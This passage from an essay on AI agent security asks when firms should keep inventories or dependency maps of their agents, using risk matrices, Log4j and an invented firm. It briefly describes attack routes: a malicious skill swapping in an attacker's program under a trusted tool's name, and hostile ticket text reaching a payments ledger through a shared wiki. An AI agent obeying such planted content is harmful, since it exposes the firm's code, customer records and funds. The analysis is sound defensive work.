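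Uniform protection also requires an inventory of agents, because a rule that every agent must run in a sandbox doesn't protect an agent that nobody knows about.

Governments that prefer to rank risks still want inventories. In January 2026, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) made the head of each US federal agency responsible for the security of that agency's software and hardware, and replaced government-wide requirements with each agency's own assessment of risk. According to GovCIO Media's *OMB Memo Rescinds Mandatory Software Security Vetting*, agencies must still keep comprehensive inventories and may ask suppliers for a software bill of materials.

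The two approaches work best together. A firm should first apply cheap protections to every agent it knows about. Nanobot's sandbox, for example, is free but off by default. The firm can then use its map to decide where to put the expensive protections.

### When everything is connected

A dependency map helps a firm decide where to spend only if some components can reach more than others. An agent that picks its tools as it works can erase those differences. Skills add to the problem because a skill describes how to achieve a goal and leaves the model to choose the tools. Pirch and colleagues point out that the same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the task, the model and the other text in the prompt.

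Suppose the invented firm gives its coding agent a terminal, unrestricted internet access and an administrator's key to the shared platform. Any package, skill or web page that influences the agent could then affect the source code, the customer records and the payments ledger. Every such package, skill or page would put the same $13 million at risk, so the firm would have to rank them by how likely each is to cause a loss, and those likelihoods are mostly guesses.

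A malicious skill can replace a trusted tool with a different program of the same name. The map would still show an arrow to the trusted tool, but the agent would be running the attacker's program.

The firm could reduce the number of tools available at one time, since drawing more arrows won't help. OpenAI recommends this in documentation that Christodorescu and colleagues quote: "Enable only the connectors needed for the current task." The firm could also put the coding agent in a sandbox and draw the sandbox as a single point. The map would then need to show only what crosses the boundary, such as approved addresses, shared folders and keys. If the firm can't enforce a boundary, it should pay to create one before paying for a more detailed map.

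### Scores that hide guesses

Many organisations rank risks with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other, where each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can do worse than random guessing when the most frequent hazards are the least severe, which is common in security.

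*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example from Cox that uses the risk matrix in a US military standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks 10 pounds once a week. Both leaks arguably get the highest frequency rating, but the matrix treats a single ounce as negligible, so it rates the first leak medium and the second high. But the first machine leaks 840 ounces (52.5 pounds) a week, more than five times as much as the second.

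A matrix could misjudge an agent's risks in the same way. Ticket search is attacked often, but the expected loss from each attack is small, so a matrix might rank it well below the gateway even if ticket search caused higher yearly losses.

The problem may be less serious in practice than in theory. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) presents a matrix for 12 infections spread by blood transfusion. The low-risk category covered a thousandfold range, but every infection rated medium had a higher calculated risk than those rated low. The matrix ranked risks in the wrong order only after the researchers added four invented data points. They recommend using matrices to inform decisions but not to drive them.

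In two randomised online experiments with 2,699 participants, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues found that risk matrices did not always present risks better than plain text (*How People Understand Risk Matrices*).

Krisper recommends replacing matrices with numerical ranges and probabilities. This avoids treating very different risks as equal, but it doesn't improve the estimates. The gateway's expected annual loss of $260,000 rests on a guessed probability, though it looks like a figure from the firm's accounts. The firm should note beside each number whether someone counted it, tested it or guessed it. If the order of two components could change within the range of the guesses, the firm should treat them as tied and protect the cheaper one first.

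### A map in the wrong hands

A complete map would also help an attacker. The attacker who entered Cloudflare's Salesforce system spent several days studying it before taking anything. Someone with a good map could skip much of that work. The map might show which credential opens the most systems, which agents share a memory, and which connections nobody monitors. Even a list of unanswered questions would show where the defenders know least.

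An attacker who could edit the map might do more harm than one who could only read it. Deleting one arrow could make a dangerous component look unimportant, and the firm might then spend less on protecting it. So the invented firm should not keep its map in the staff wiki, which every employee and at least one agent can edit.

Keeping the map secret would not hide the system, especially if the firm uses open-source agents with default settings. The attacks on Cline and Cursor apparently succeeded without a stolen map. The risk of theft is a good reason to limit access to the map but a weak reason not to make one. The firm could show each team only its own agents and their immediate connections, and let a few security staff see the whole map. It should also log changes to the map and keep an offline copy, because it will need the map most when an attacker may already be in its systems.

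### When upkeep costs more than it saves

A map needs regular checking and correction because components change without warning. If this takes four hours a week at $75 an hour, for example, it costs $15,000 over 50 weeks.

For the invented firm, the map would easily pay for itself if it led the firm to buy the four best protections instead of protecting only the gateway and the platform. That choice avoids another $150,000 in expected losses and costs $15,000 less. But even an accurate map would save nothing if it only confirmed what the firm already planned to buy.

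A shop with one agent that drafts replies for the owner to send might expect to lose $8,000 a year. Even a perfect map could not prevent enough of that loss to justify $15,000 of upkeep. A one-page list that the owner checks for two hours every three months would cost $600 a year. The case is different for a small firm whose one agent can make large payments, because the possible loss matters more than the number of agents.

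Automatic scanners make components easier to find, but people still have to decide what to do about them. A scanner that produces hundreds of findings can increase that work. If nobody has time to read the results, the firm would do better to remove an unused tool than to buy another scanner.

### Do inventories change what happens?

The best-known evidence comes from ordinary software. Log4j is a free package that programs use to record events, and developers have built it into thousands of other packages. In December 2021, the public learned of a flaw, often called Log4Shell, that let an attacker run code by getting a program to record a specially written message. One technology company saw scanning for the flaw jump within two hours of its publication, and five days after publication Cloudflare saw 400 attempts per second to exploit it. Organisations had to find their copies of Log4j quickly,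 but many did not know where to look.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigates major cyber incidents for the US government, gathered evidence from nearly 80 organisations and individuals. According to ASIS International's *The Long Tail of Log4j*, the board found that organisations responded more effectively if they already understood how they used Log4j and had the staff and procedures to act. Few organisations were in that position. One federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response, about 16 years of full-time work for one person. Federal News Network reports that responses like this delayed other important work, including fixes for other flaws.

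This is reasonable evidence that knowing where a component is helps people respond faster, and it is easy to see why. But the evidence doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the inventory. Organisations with good records probably also had more security staff and better procedures. The 33,000 hours also include work no inventory could have avoided, such as testing and installing the fixes.

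The board recommended accurate inventories and better SBOM tools, but its recommendation does not show that either reduces losses. Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) quotes Vought's memo, which criticises the rules that followed for imposing "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes". Those rules covered what suppliers had to tell agencies about their security, so dropping them is little evidence about the value of an organisation's own inventory. Still, "unproven" fairly describes the claim that inventories lower breach rates or lead to better spending decisions.

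No controlled study appears to have compared similar organisations with and without AI agent maps to see which respond faster, suffer fewer breaches or spend their money better. The experience with Log4j probably applies to the packages inside agents, since finding a faulty package is much the same task there as in other software. It is less relevant to poisoned memories, excessive permissions or hostile tickets, where knowing that a component exists is only the first step.

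### Choosing between a rough list and a full graph

A rough list of dependencies is enough if a firm has a few agents with fixed tools, the agents don't share credentials or memory, and a person approves anything expensive or irreversible. Someone who understands all the agents should also be able to check the list in an hour or two. The list needs only each agent's owner, tools, data, credentials and suppliers, and how to switch the agent off.

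A full graph is worth building when a list can't show how harm would spread. This happens when agents hand work to one another, share a platform, or read stores that other agents write to. A firm that publishes software also has a strong reason to build one, because a route from a harmless-looking agent to a release could put its customers at risk. In each case, the possible losses must be large enough to justify the cost of upkeep, and the firm needs enough control over its agents' tools for the graph's arrows to be reliable.

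The hypothetical firm has only three agents, but text from a stranger could pass from a ticket through the wiki to the payments ledger. The firm should draw the routes to its ledger, customer records and source code, which would fit on one page, and leave the packages in automatically generated lists.

A firm that is unsure whether it needs a dependency map could run a short drill. It picks a component and asks staff to name every agent that relies on it and every credential they would revoke if an attacker took it over. If staff can answer correctly within an hour using a rough list, the firm can spend the money for a map on something else.
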